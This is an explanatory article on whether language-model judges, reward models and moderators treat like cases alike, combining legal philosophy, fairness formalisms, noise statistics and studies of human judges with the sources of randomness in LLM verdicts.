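# Treating like cases alike when language models act as judges and graders

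## What it means for an AI judge to treat like cases alike

An AI judge is a machine-learning system that reads a piece of text and returns a verdict on it, such as a mark for an essay, a choice between two answers, or a ruling on whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Most AI judges today are, or derive from, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They took over this work largely because people could not keep up with the volume. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot on ten thousand questions cannot easily hire enough readers, and neither can a platform that receives millions of posts a day.

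People who rely on such verdicts expect two equally good essays to get the same mark, whichever one the judge reads first. Lawyers and philosophers call this treating like cases alike. It differs from accuracy. A grader who takes two marks off every essay is wrong each time but treats every student the same, while a grader who is right on average may be generous to one student and harsh with the next. Treating like cases alike also matters for human oversight of AI, because developers now learn much of what they know about their models' behaviour from the verdicts of other models.

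### Judges, reward models and moderators

An *LLM judge* is an ordinary language model instructed to evaluate something. Its input is text that contains the instructions, usually some criteria, the original question, one or two answers, and sometimes a reference answer. Its output is also text, typically a number, a letter or a pass/fail verdict, often with a written explanation. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe LLM judging as the dominant way of evaluating language models and point to hundreds of documented industrial deployments. Researchers have also tried LLM judges on human work. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used 26 of them to grade essays from the Thai bar exam.

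A *reward model* takes in a request and a response and returns a single number, without reasons. Developers train it, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give better responses higher numbers. They then use these scores, which usually nobody reads individually, to pick the best of several drafts or to train another model to produce responses that score well.

An *AI moderator* decides whether content breaks a written policy. It takes a post, perhaps with some of the surrounding conversation, and returns a label such as "allowed" or "violates the rule on threats". The platform then leaves the post up, removes it or passes it to a human reviewer. Some moderators are LLMs that receive the policy's text along with the post. Others are smaller models that were trained on past decisions and never receive the policy's text.

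The categories overlap, since an LLM judge's scores can serve as training rewards. A more useful distinction is between verdicts on people and verdicts on machines. A student or someone posting online who is treated worse than an equal can complain of unfairness. Inconsistent scoring isn't unfair to a chatbot's answer in this way, but it still makes the comparison the scores were meant to support unreliable.

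### The principle, and the charge that it is empty

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He thought everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, but that people disagree about what merit is. Democrats look to free status, oligarchs to wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats to excellence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the maxim "like cases should be treated alike" to both the *Ethics* and Plato's *Laws*. *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a paper on equality before the law, doubts the attribution because the passage usually cited seems to be about allocating goods by desert.

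The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the maxim "treat like cases alike" its best-known modern discussion in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Any set of people resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, so the maxim is, in Hart's phrase, "an empty form" until somebody settles which resemblances matter. For example, a court should treat a red-haired murderer like any other murderer but an insane one differently, and the maxim alone doesn't establish that sanity is relevant and hair color is not.

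The law professor Peter Westen used this observation to argue, in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), that the principle has no content of its own. No two people are alike in every respect, and all people are alike in some respect, so "alike" has to mean alike in the respects that some moral or legal standard makes relevant. But a judge who has that standard can apply it to each person in turn, and will have treated like cases alike without comparing them. Westen concluded that the principle is superfluous, and also harmful, because people mistake it for a source of rights and reason badly as a result. He wanted lawyers to give it up.

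Part of this objection is easy to answer for judges who apply a written standard. Hart separated criticism of a law from criticism of its application. When we ask whether an official applied a law evenly, the law itself determines which features count. The same is true of a marking rubric or a content policy. If a rubric awards points for argument and evidence and none for the writer's name, the name is irrelevant, and we need no further theory of justice to see that. But an AI moderator can apply a bad policy with perfect consistency, just as Hart saw that an official can administer an unjust law with perfect fairness.

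*Judge AI* (2026) gave language models legal cases from earlier experiments on federal judges and law students. The judges had responded to how sympathetic a party was, although the law gave sympathy no weight. The models ignored it, as the students had. The models and the students were therefore more even-handed by the law's own standard of which features are relevant, though some people will think the judges were wiser.

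The harder part of Westen's objection is that once a standard supplies the relevant features, there seems to be no reason to talk about likeness. Steven J. Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, replied that applying a rule also requires judgments of likeness. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but if a state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, those words do not settle whether the act is speech. A court has to ask whether it is more like a public speech against the governor or more like hanging an actual person. Burton concluded that if emptiness is a reason to abandon comparison, it is equally a reason to abandon rules. A content policy against "harassment" also leaves some cases unsettled, and an AI moderator has to make these judgments thousands of times a day.

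A plainer reason to keep the principle is that standards often permit more than one decision. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* allows for this by counting two cases as alike when the same set of actions is permissible in each. Suppose a rubric permits either a 7 or an 8 for essays of a certain quality. A grader who gives one student an 8 and another a 7 for equally good essays of that quality has followed the rubric. The second student still has a grievance, but it can be found only by comparing the two cases.

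Under that definition, a tester must know which verdicts are permissible before deciding whether two cases are alike. A narrower definition, more practical for testing, is that *like cases* do not differ in any feature the governing standard makes relevant. A tester can construct two such cases without knowing what verdict either deserves.

### A formal version

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to write the principle down as a constraint on software. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had in mind programs that sort people, for instance by deciding which credit card offer a visitor to a website will see. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two individuals x and y, which is small when the two are similar for the purposes of the task. The program M gives each individual a probability of each possible outcome. In its general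 form the requirement is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and L is a constant. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues set L to 1, so the difference in treatment cannot exceed the difference between the people. With only two outcomes, the simplest D is the gap between the two probabilities. If two posts lie 0.05 apart and a moderator removes one of them with probability 0.60, it must remove the other with probability between 0.55 and 0.65.

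The condition requires identical cases to have the same chance of each verdict, but it doesn't require them to receive the same verdict. A moderator that tosses a coin over each of two identical posts complies, even if it removes one and keeps the other. Likewise, an AI judge can be fair in this sense and still give identical essays different marks. A moderator that gave every post the same chance of removal, whatever it contained, would also comply. Dwork and colleagues rule out such useless programs by separately requiring that the program serve its owner's purposes as well as the constraint allows.

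Dwork and colleagues count access to the distance measure d among the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose a measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. Westen's objection applies here too, because the inequality doesn't forbid any particular treatment until someone specifies d.

### Three grades of likeness

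An investigator can test an AI judge using only pairs of cases at distance zero, without a complete distance measure. These pairs come in three types, and each takes more argument to defend than the one before.

The easiest kind of likeness to defend is *identical input*, where the tester sends exactly the same text to the same judge twice, so there is no difference between the cases. Verdicts can still change because language models commonly choose their words partly at random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the share of changed verdicts ranged from under 0.25% for one model to as much as 9.71% for another.

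In the next kind of test, the *meaning-preserving edit*, the tester rewords a sentence, swaps the order of two answers or adds some slang, and expects the same verdict. This assumes that the edit is irrelevant under the grading standard. The order of the answers is irrelevant under almost any standard, but a spelling mistake is irrelevant only under some, such as when the question is whether an answer is factually right, and matters if the rubric gives marks for spelling. Judges also vary a good deal in how often these edits change their verdicts. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), surface edits of a single type flipped about 2% of the most robust model's verdicts and around 12% of a weaker model's.

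A judge can be consistent when it sees identical input again but inconsistent when the input is edited. Norman and colleagues found two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose test–retest reliability (how far a judge agrees with itself when it judges the same items again) was at least 0.95. Both still favoured answers based on their position, departing from an even split between the two positions by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. High reliability doesn't rule out this bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

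The last grade is *matched cases*, which are different cases that are equal on every relevant feature. They might be two essays that make different arguments equally well, or two posts by different people that break the same rule to the same degree. People usually have matched cases in mind when they invoke the principle, since students rarely hand in identical essays. This grade is also by far the hardest to test.

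*Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Chinese courts. One thief took an iPhone worth 4,000 yuan in a snack bar and got six months in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan. Another, in a different region, took a Samsung phone of the same value from a jacket in a restaurant and got nine months and a fine of 4,000 yuan. Someone could defend the longer sentence, despite the apparent inconsistency, by saying that the second thief was working in the restaurant, or that going through a diner's jacket is worse than picking up a phone. Real cases differ in countless ways, so a defender of any two unequal verdicts can usually find some difference and call it relevant.

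Checking whether like cases are treated alike is also circular, because the only way to establish that two essays deserve the same mark is to mark them. That judgment is of the same kind as the one being tested and may be just as unsteady. Wang and colleagues, who say it is difficult to decide whether two real cases are similar, avoided having to match cases by training a separate sentencing model on each region's past decisions and running all the models on the same case files. This method can show that regions differ, but not that a particular defendant received a harsher sentence than someone in a similar case. Other researchers write artificial cases that differ only in one irrelevant fact, such as how likeable a party is. This ensures that the cases are alike but makes them somewhat less realistic.

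### Bias and noise

When like cases get different verdicts, we still need to know how large the problem is and what kind it is. The standard terms come from research on human professionals, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein brought together in *Noise* (2021). *Bias* is the average error, in one direction, of a set of judgments. *Noise* is unwanted variation among judgments that should be the same. The definition includes "unwanted" because some variation is welcome. As Kahneman remarked to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical.

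Noise among several judges has three components. *Level noise*, or severity, is variation in how harsh judges are on average. On one measure in *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector AI, one judge model gave a mean score of 0.898 and another 0.823. *Stable pattern noise* comes from lasting differences in which cases judges treat harshly. Two graders may have the same average while one marks down long essays and the other marks down essays without examples. *Occasion noise* is variation between the same judge's verdicts on the same input at different times or, for a model, in different calls.

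Each component is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. Standard deviations do not add up but their squares do, which gives two equations:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so one large error counts for more than several small ones. *Noise* first splits noise into level noise and pattern noise, with occasion noise included in the pattern component. To separate occasion noise from the rest of that component, an investigator needs judges who score the same case more than once.

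A small example shows the arithmetic. Two judges score two essays, twice each, and both essays deserve a 5.

| | First call | Second call | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, essay 1 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Judge A, essay 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Judge B, essay 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Judge B, essay 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The eight scores average 6, one point above what the essays deserve, so the bias is 1. Judge A averages 7 and Judge B averages 5, each one point from the overall average, so level noise squared is 1. On average, A scores essay 1 half a point above its own overall average and essay 2 half a point below it, and B does the reverse. A difference in severity alone would not produce these half-point shifts, so their square, 0.25, is the stable pattern component. When a judge is called twice on the same essay, the two scores are half a point above and below their average, so occasion noise squared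 is also 0.25.

Noise squared is therefore 1.5, and adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of 2.5. The direct calculation agrees. The errors are 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, −1, 1 and 0; their squares sum to 20, and 20 divided by 8 is 2.5. (The sum comes out exactly because the average error is the same for both essays. Where it differs from case to case, the bias has to be squared case by case and then averaged. And with real data two calls are too few to tell a lasting pattern from luck.)

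The bias in this example depends on the assumption that both essays deserve a 5. In real marking there may be no correct score. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, points out that *Noise* concedes the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because error presupposes a true value. But we can compute the noise components (1, 0.25 and 0.25) without knowing what the essays deserve, so we can audit an AI judge for consistency on questions where people dispute the right answer.

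The components also behave differently when a single judge does all the judging, as often happens with AI. If Judge A works alone, level noise disappears because there is no other judge to be harsher or milder than, but what counted as level noise in the panel becomes bias. A's bias is 2 and its mean squared error is 4.5, while B alone would have had no bias and a mean squared error of 0.5. Judge A's leaning towards essay 1 also remains, and it gives one student a consistent one-point advantage over an equal. Repeating the call will not expose this leaning, because it recurs every time.

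"The same judge" has no obvious meaning when the judge is a language model. Rewording the instructions can change the verdicts even when the meaning stays the same, an effect known as *wording dependence*. Investigators can treat the reworded version as a second judge or as a second occasion for the first. Either choice is defensible, but it determines whether the change in verdicts counts as variation between judges or within one judge.

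### Agreement beyond chance

Many verdicts are labels, such as "remove" or "keep", and for these it is more usual to report how often two judges agree. The raw percentage can flatter them badly. Suppose that two AI moderators each remove 10% of posts and choose them independently of each other. They will both remove 1% of posts and both keep 81%, and so agree on 82% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

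κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. If the moderators agree on 91% of posts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance, and a negative kappa means it is worse.

The correction for chance can look large. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. They probably go too far in presenting gaps of this size as a measure of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability, because their percentage leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie. They describe the labels as balanced between the first answer, the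 second and a tie, so chance agreement would be about a third, and 84.9% agreement would convert to a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.511 presumably comes from ties, which are hard for judges to identify.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more complicated data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, or any number of repeated runs by one judge, even when some scores are missing. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 7 against an 8 counts for less than a 2 against an 8, whereas kappa in its basic form counts both equally. For two judges and unordered labels, the two measures give similar values.

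In the Thai bar-exam study, LLM judges working without the official model answer agreed with one another more than the human examiners did (an alpha of 0.47 versus 0.36). This doesn't show that the models were right more often, and the study recommends checking which legitimate readings of the law a panel of models fails to cover.

Both coefficients depend on the cases as well as on the judges. In the essay example, the two essays deserve the same mark, so there is no real difference for the judges to agree on. Alpha is about −0.17 when the four scores for each essay are treated as four ratings. The same two judges, with the same noise, would have a high alpha on a batch of essays whose deserved marks ran from 1 to 10. If two studies report different alphas, their judges may be equally consistent, and the cases may just vary more in one study than in the other.

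## Noise studies of human judges

Researchers first measured noise in people, and they now use the same study designs to test AI judges. The simplest design is to give many professionals the same file and compare their answers. In 1974, the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont ran this kind of test on themselves.

### One file, many professionals

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports an experiment that Marvin Frankel, a judge in Manhattan, helped organise. At the time, a US federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts hardly ever reviewed the choice. Frankel considered this incompatible with the rule of law. Fifty judges each received about thirty presentence reports, five a week for six weeks. Probation officers prepare these reports on convicted defendants. Twenty of the reports described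 real defendants under altered names, and the organisers chose them to resemble the courts' everyday cases.

The table gives the prison terms in three of those twenty cases, each sentenced by 45 to 48 judges. It leaves out fines and any probation that followed prison.

| Case | Most severe | Sixth most severe | Median | Sixth least severe | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
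| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | Probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five most severe and five least severe sentences.

This spread did not come from a few notoriously harsh or lenient judges. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges from most to least severe in each of thirteen cases, and 29 of the 50 had an average rank close to the middle. Of those 29, 26 had been among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that overall severity explains about a sixth of the variation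 in rank, and some of that sixth is due to chance.

Most of the disagreement was therefore pattern noise. Since each judge sentenced each defendant only once, the study can't separate lasting differences in outlook from the effects of a judge's mood that day. Partridge and Eldridge thought the data were compatible with every judge having a rational and consistent approach, provided there were several such approaches among the judges.

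They also looked for a single dispute that might account for the rest. Ten further reports came in two versions, and half the judges received each. In one case, the defendant had pleaded guilty in one version and been convicted at trial in the other. In another case, he was addicted to heroin in only one version. The judges disagreed about how much some of these facts should matter, but settling those disputes would hardly have narrowed the range of sentences, except possibly the one over a special sentence available for young offenders.

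Because the judges were sentencing on paper and nobody went to prison, they may have taken less care. Partridge and Eldridge checked this by looking only at experienced judges and familiar types of crime, and found much the same spread. A more serious objection is that parole in those years released many prisoners well before their sentences ended, so two judges who wanted the same punishment could have written down different sentences. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, cite a reanalysis that traced much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different assumptions about how long a defendant would really serve. Those assumptions can't explain why one judge chose prison and another probation, though.

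A few years later, a national survey dealt with the parole problem by asking judges how long each offender should actually serve. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, sent interviewers to 264 federal judges and analysed the answers of 208. Each judge sentenced sixteen invented offenders, half bank robbers and half fraudsters, on the basis of seven facts. The researchers varied the facts in a balanced way so they could calculate how much of the variation in sentences came from each source.

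| Source of variation | Prison term | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Judge's overall severity | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions | 34% | 44% | 58% |

An interaction here means that the effect of one factor depends on another. For prison terms, about 23 of the 34 percentage points came from judges reacting differently to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. This pattern noise was about as large as the differences in the judges' overall severity. Together, the two affected sentences about as much as everything the judges knew about the crime and the offender. The published figures imply that the judges' average sentences had a standard deviation of about two and a half years, around an overall average of seven years.

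These percentages depend heavily on the choice of cases. Clancy and colleagues used extremes, such as no criminal record versus twelve arrests, or amounts under $1,000 versus over $100,000. If the offenders had been more alike, differences between judges would probably have accounted for a larger share of the variation, even if the judges were equally noisy.

*Noise* describes how Kahneman and his colleagues applied the method at an insurance company. Managers wrote realistic cases, and underwriters, who set the price of policies, priced them independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two prices by their average. The median result was 55%, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700. Claims adjusters, who estimate what the company will have to pay out, differed by a median of 43%. Executives had expected about 10%. The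 book doesn't name the company, so the figures are hard for outsiders to check.

### Real cases assigned by lot

Many courts assign cases to judges at random or nearly so. Over enough cases, each judge receives a similar mix, so a large gap between two judges' averages must come from the judges. Comparing these averages uses decisions with real consequences, but no two judges decide the same case.

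*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared judges' decisions in United States asylum cases. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. That gap is too wide to be plausibly explained by chance in how cases were assigned.

Smaller gaps between judges may be due to chance. Two judges with identical habits will still have slightly different averages because each hears a limited number of cases, so a researcher who takes every gap at face value will always find some inconsistency. Anderson and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates how much the judges' true averages vary, after allowing for chance differences in their caseloads.

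Even perfectly measured average rates don't show how often judges would decide the same case differently, as Fischman (2014) explains in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. Suppose that two judges each grant 50% of claims, so the difference between their averages is zero. They might grant the same half and never disagree. They might grant opposite halves, so that every outcome depends on which judge hears the claim. Or they might both toss coins and disagree half the time.

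The averages do set limits on the disagreement. If the judges grant shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of cases, then:

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ share of cases decided differently ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂)

For two judges who each grant 50% of claims, the limits are 0 and 100%. The lower limit applies only if the more generous judge grants every claim the stricter one would grant, plus some others. The judges must agree completely on which claims are stronger and differ only over how strong a claim must be to be granted.

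Fischman illustrates the formula with two Supreme Court justices whose votes on the same cases are on record. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted liberal in 29% of cases and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62%. Those rates alone would allow disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and the two actually disagreed in 41%.

The lower limit was fairly close for those two, but it may not be elsewhere. Gaps between averages reflect level noise but not pattern noise, which was the larger part of the disagreement in the 1974 experiment. A study of average rates would have made many of those fifty judges look almost the same.

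Fischman examined 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants that the New York immigration court decided in 2003. Among judges with at least fifty of these cases, the share granted ranged from 2% to 89%. Two judges picked at random would therefore have disagreed on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims.

He also calculated what such gaps imply about mistakes. If every claim had one legally correct answer, the judges must have got at least 20% of them wrong. If the law left 20% of the claims open, so that either answer was permissible, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. If the judges made no mistakes, the law must have left at least 84% of the claims open. The calculation can't establish which combination is true, but anyone who defends the court's record has to specify how much of asylum law they think is discretionary.

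More information can raise the lower limit on disagreement. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, used data from the successive stages in which different decision-makers handle a case. It found that judges would disagree on at least 17% of appeals, while the usual method gave a minimum of about 7%. If judges instead approved appeals at random at the average rate of 14%, they would disagree on about 24%. The study also rejected the assumption that judges rank cases in the same order and differ only in how strong a case must be for approval.

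Researchers have to allow for differences between cases when courts don't assign them randomly. Wang and colleagues trained models to sentence using past decisions from different groups of Chinese cases. They found much more inconsistency between regions than between male and female defendants, and more inconsistency for minor crimes. Their index may partly explain the second finding, because it divides disagreement by the spread of the real sentences, so a difference of a month counts for more when all the sentences for an offence are short.

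### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice combined the strengths of the two designs by sending the same real submissions to separate committees. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, did this with about a tenth of the papers. Both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%).

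The committees disagreed more often about accepted papers, with each rejecting about half of the papers the other accepted. Because most submissions are rejected, two committees can agree often just by rejecting most papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for such chance agreement, is about 0.33.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Rerunning the process would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers. Their analysis suggested that a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary.

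Each committee's verdict combined several reviews and some discussion, so these figures show how much noise remains after a fair amount of averaging. The noise seems to be concentrated among the better papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined the first experiment and found no relation between reviewers' scores and how often the accepted papers were later cited. Among the rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

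### The same professional, the same case again

None of these studies can isolate occasion noise, because no judge or committee decided the same case twice. Isolating it requires giving the same professional the same case again, after they have had time to forget it.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested whether 72 examiners would repeat their own decisions. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints they had already compared about seven months earlier. Examiners repeated 89% of their original decisions that a pair matched and 90% of their decisions that it did not. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer, and they clustered on certain difficult pairs.

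Four of the original decisions had been false matches, the kind of mistake that can send an innocent person to prison. No examiner repeated one, which suggests that a second look by the same person could catch such mistakes, although four cases are too few to establish much. When examiners had wrongly ruled out a match, they repeated the mistake 30% of the time, so a second look by the same person would have missed those errors.

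A retest can show that people's judgments vary, but it doesn't explain why. The best-known attempt to explain it is the "hungry judge" study, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011). It examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on parole requests. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of the day. The rate fell almost to zero as the session went on, then returned to about 65% after the judges took a break to eat.

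Comparing rulings from just before and just after a break only works if the prisoners in the two groups were alike. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, asked people involved in the hearings and learned that the order wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had lawyers.

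Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016) then proposed another possible cause in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long when a break is near, the last cases before the break will mostly be quick refusals, whether or not the judges are hungry. His simulations suggested that this could produce a good part of the drop in favourable rulings.

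Tiredness or hunger may still affect judges, but the famous graph can't show how much. An effect that takes the success rate from 65% to nearly zero would be astonishingly large. The fingerprint study is much better evidence of occasion noise, because the examiners saw the same prints both times.

### Guidelines, structure and review

Frankel's campaign helped produce the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, and federal sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987. Judges used the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record to find the right box in a grid of 258. Each box gave a range of sentences, with a maximum about 25% above the minimum. Judges could depart from the range only for limited reasons.

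Anderson and colleagues compared the same judges before and after the change, using courts that assigned cases at random. They counted dismissals and acquittals as sentences of zero, because only complete caseloads are comparable. The expected gap between two typical judges in the same courthouse fell from 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The gap fell by about a third relative to the average sentence but by only a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer.

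The guidelines probably caused most of the change, but Congress also passed laws setting high minimum sentences during this period, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. It also left out prosecutors, whose choice of charges matters more when judges have less freedom. Fischman's point applies to both figures, since a gap between averages is little guide to how often judges would disagree on the same defendant. Later history supports the view that the guidelines made a difference. The Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, and *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) found that differences between judges then roughly doubled.

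The Sentencing Commission's own evaluation was less informative. It grouped cases by the factors the guidelines treat as relevant, then measured how much sentences varied within each group. Anderson and colleagues observe that this mostly confirmed that judges were following the guidelines. It could not show whether the guidelines ignored important facts about defendants.

Discussion among colleagues seems to reduce disagreement between judges less than written rules do. In one of the New York districts in the 1974 experiment, judges had to consult two colleagues before passing any sentence. All had at least two years' experience of these councils, yet when they sentenced alone for the experiment, they disagreed about as widely as judges elsewhere. The councils had not given them a common approach to use on their own. The councils may have brought sentences closer together in the cases they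 discussed, but the experiment didn't test this.

The best evidence on structured judgment comes from job interviews. *A Meta-Analysis of Interrater and Internal Consistency Reliability of Selection Interviews* (Conway, Jako and Goodman, 1995) pooled 111 estimates of how closely interviewers agree. Asking every candidate the same questions improved agreement, especially when the interviewers met the candidates separately. Rating several qualities one by one also helped when a fixed formula combined the ratings, but there was no sign of a benefit when interviewers combined them by intuition.

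Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, ran a randomised trial with food safety inspectors in the Seattle area. For about four months, half of them visited restaurants in pairs, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time when inspecting the same kitchen. The department used these disagreements to write guidance and train staff. Afterwards, the inspectors who had worked in pairs recorded 17% to 19% more violations when working alone than the control group did, and they appeared to differ less from one another.

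For almost fifteen years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on benefits for former members of the US armed forces, had staff lawyers check a random 5% of its draft decisions. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the checked decisions with the rest, in a set of nearly 600,000 cases. Checking had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court overturned the decision. Internal records suggested that this was because the reviewers' findings also supplied the board's official accuracy score, which gave the programme an incentive to find few errors.

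### Algorithms as a cure for noise

*Noise* recommends several of these remedies, along with the more drastic one of using mechanical rules, which leave no room for discretion and give the same answer whenever they receive the same facts. The book treats such rules, including simple formulas and AI, as free of noise. Part of its evidence comes from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who found in 1970 that a formula fitted to a clinician's past judgments often predicted patients' diagnoses better than the clinician did, apparently because it applied the clinician's approach consistently.

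*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, objects that this treats machine learning like ordinary programming. Programmers know what is in the rules they write, but a machine-learning model derives its rule from examples, and if those examples are human decisions, it may learn their noise too. The risk is greatest when a model fits its training data so closely that it reproduces chance variations. A model trained only on the harshest judges' sentences would apply their severity to every defendant.

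According to the review, the result can be described either as noisy judgment by the model or as consistent judgment with bias in place of noise. The second description fits the usual definitions better, because a judge's severity counts as bias once that judge decides every case.

The review then argues that this exchange contradicts the book's assumption that bias and noise contribute independently to error. That seems to read too much into the assumption. The error equation only adds the squares of the two, so a remedy for one could still change the other. Goldberg's result also shows that a model doesn't have to reproduce all the noise in its examples, since unrelated lapses tend to cancel out over many cases, though biases shared by most of the human judges do not.

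The review is more convincing when it says that *Noise* assumes, without arguing for it, that noise is unwanted. A designer who wants to train a sentencing model on both lenient and average judges has to decide whose sentences are right, and can't do that by appealing to consistency. The review also notes that people make noisy judgments throughout the development of an AI system, when they choose the data, the tests and the threshold for releasing it.

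*Noise* came out in 2021, before chatbots that choose their words partly at random were widely used, so its claim that a machine always gives the same answer to the same case was more natural then than it is now. Even a model that does so may not remove noise from a whole system. The review points out that training often involves random steps, so two models trained from scratch on the same data can turn out differently. If two courts each adopted a different one, a defendant's sentence could still depend on which court heard the case.

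## Repeated calls: the same judge, the same case

The fingerprint examiners needed time to forget their first answers, but a language model normally keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an investigator can send it the same essay twenty times in an hour and count how often the mark changes. The main precaution is to switch off caching, which returns a stored reply when the same request comes in again.

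### Why identical input can produce different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a judge must answer with a single letter and that, at a temperature of 1, "A" has a probability of 60% and "B" 40%. The judge will return B in four calls out of ten. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most probable token every time, so the judge should always return A.

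Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, so chance can affect the verdict through the explanation. A different word in the first sentence can lead to a different argument and a different verdict.

Verdicts still vary at temperature 0 because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,230 gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering post from an AI company, gives an example in which eight numbers, added in 10,000 random orders, produce 102 different totals.

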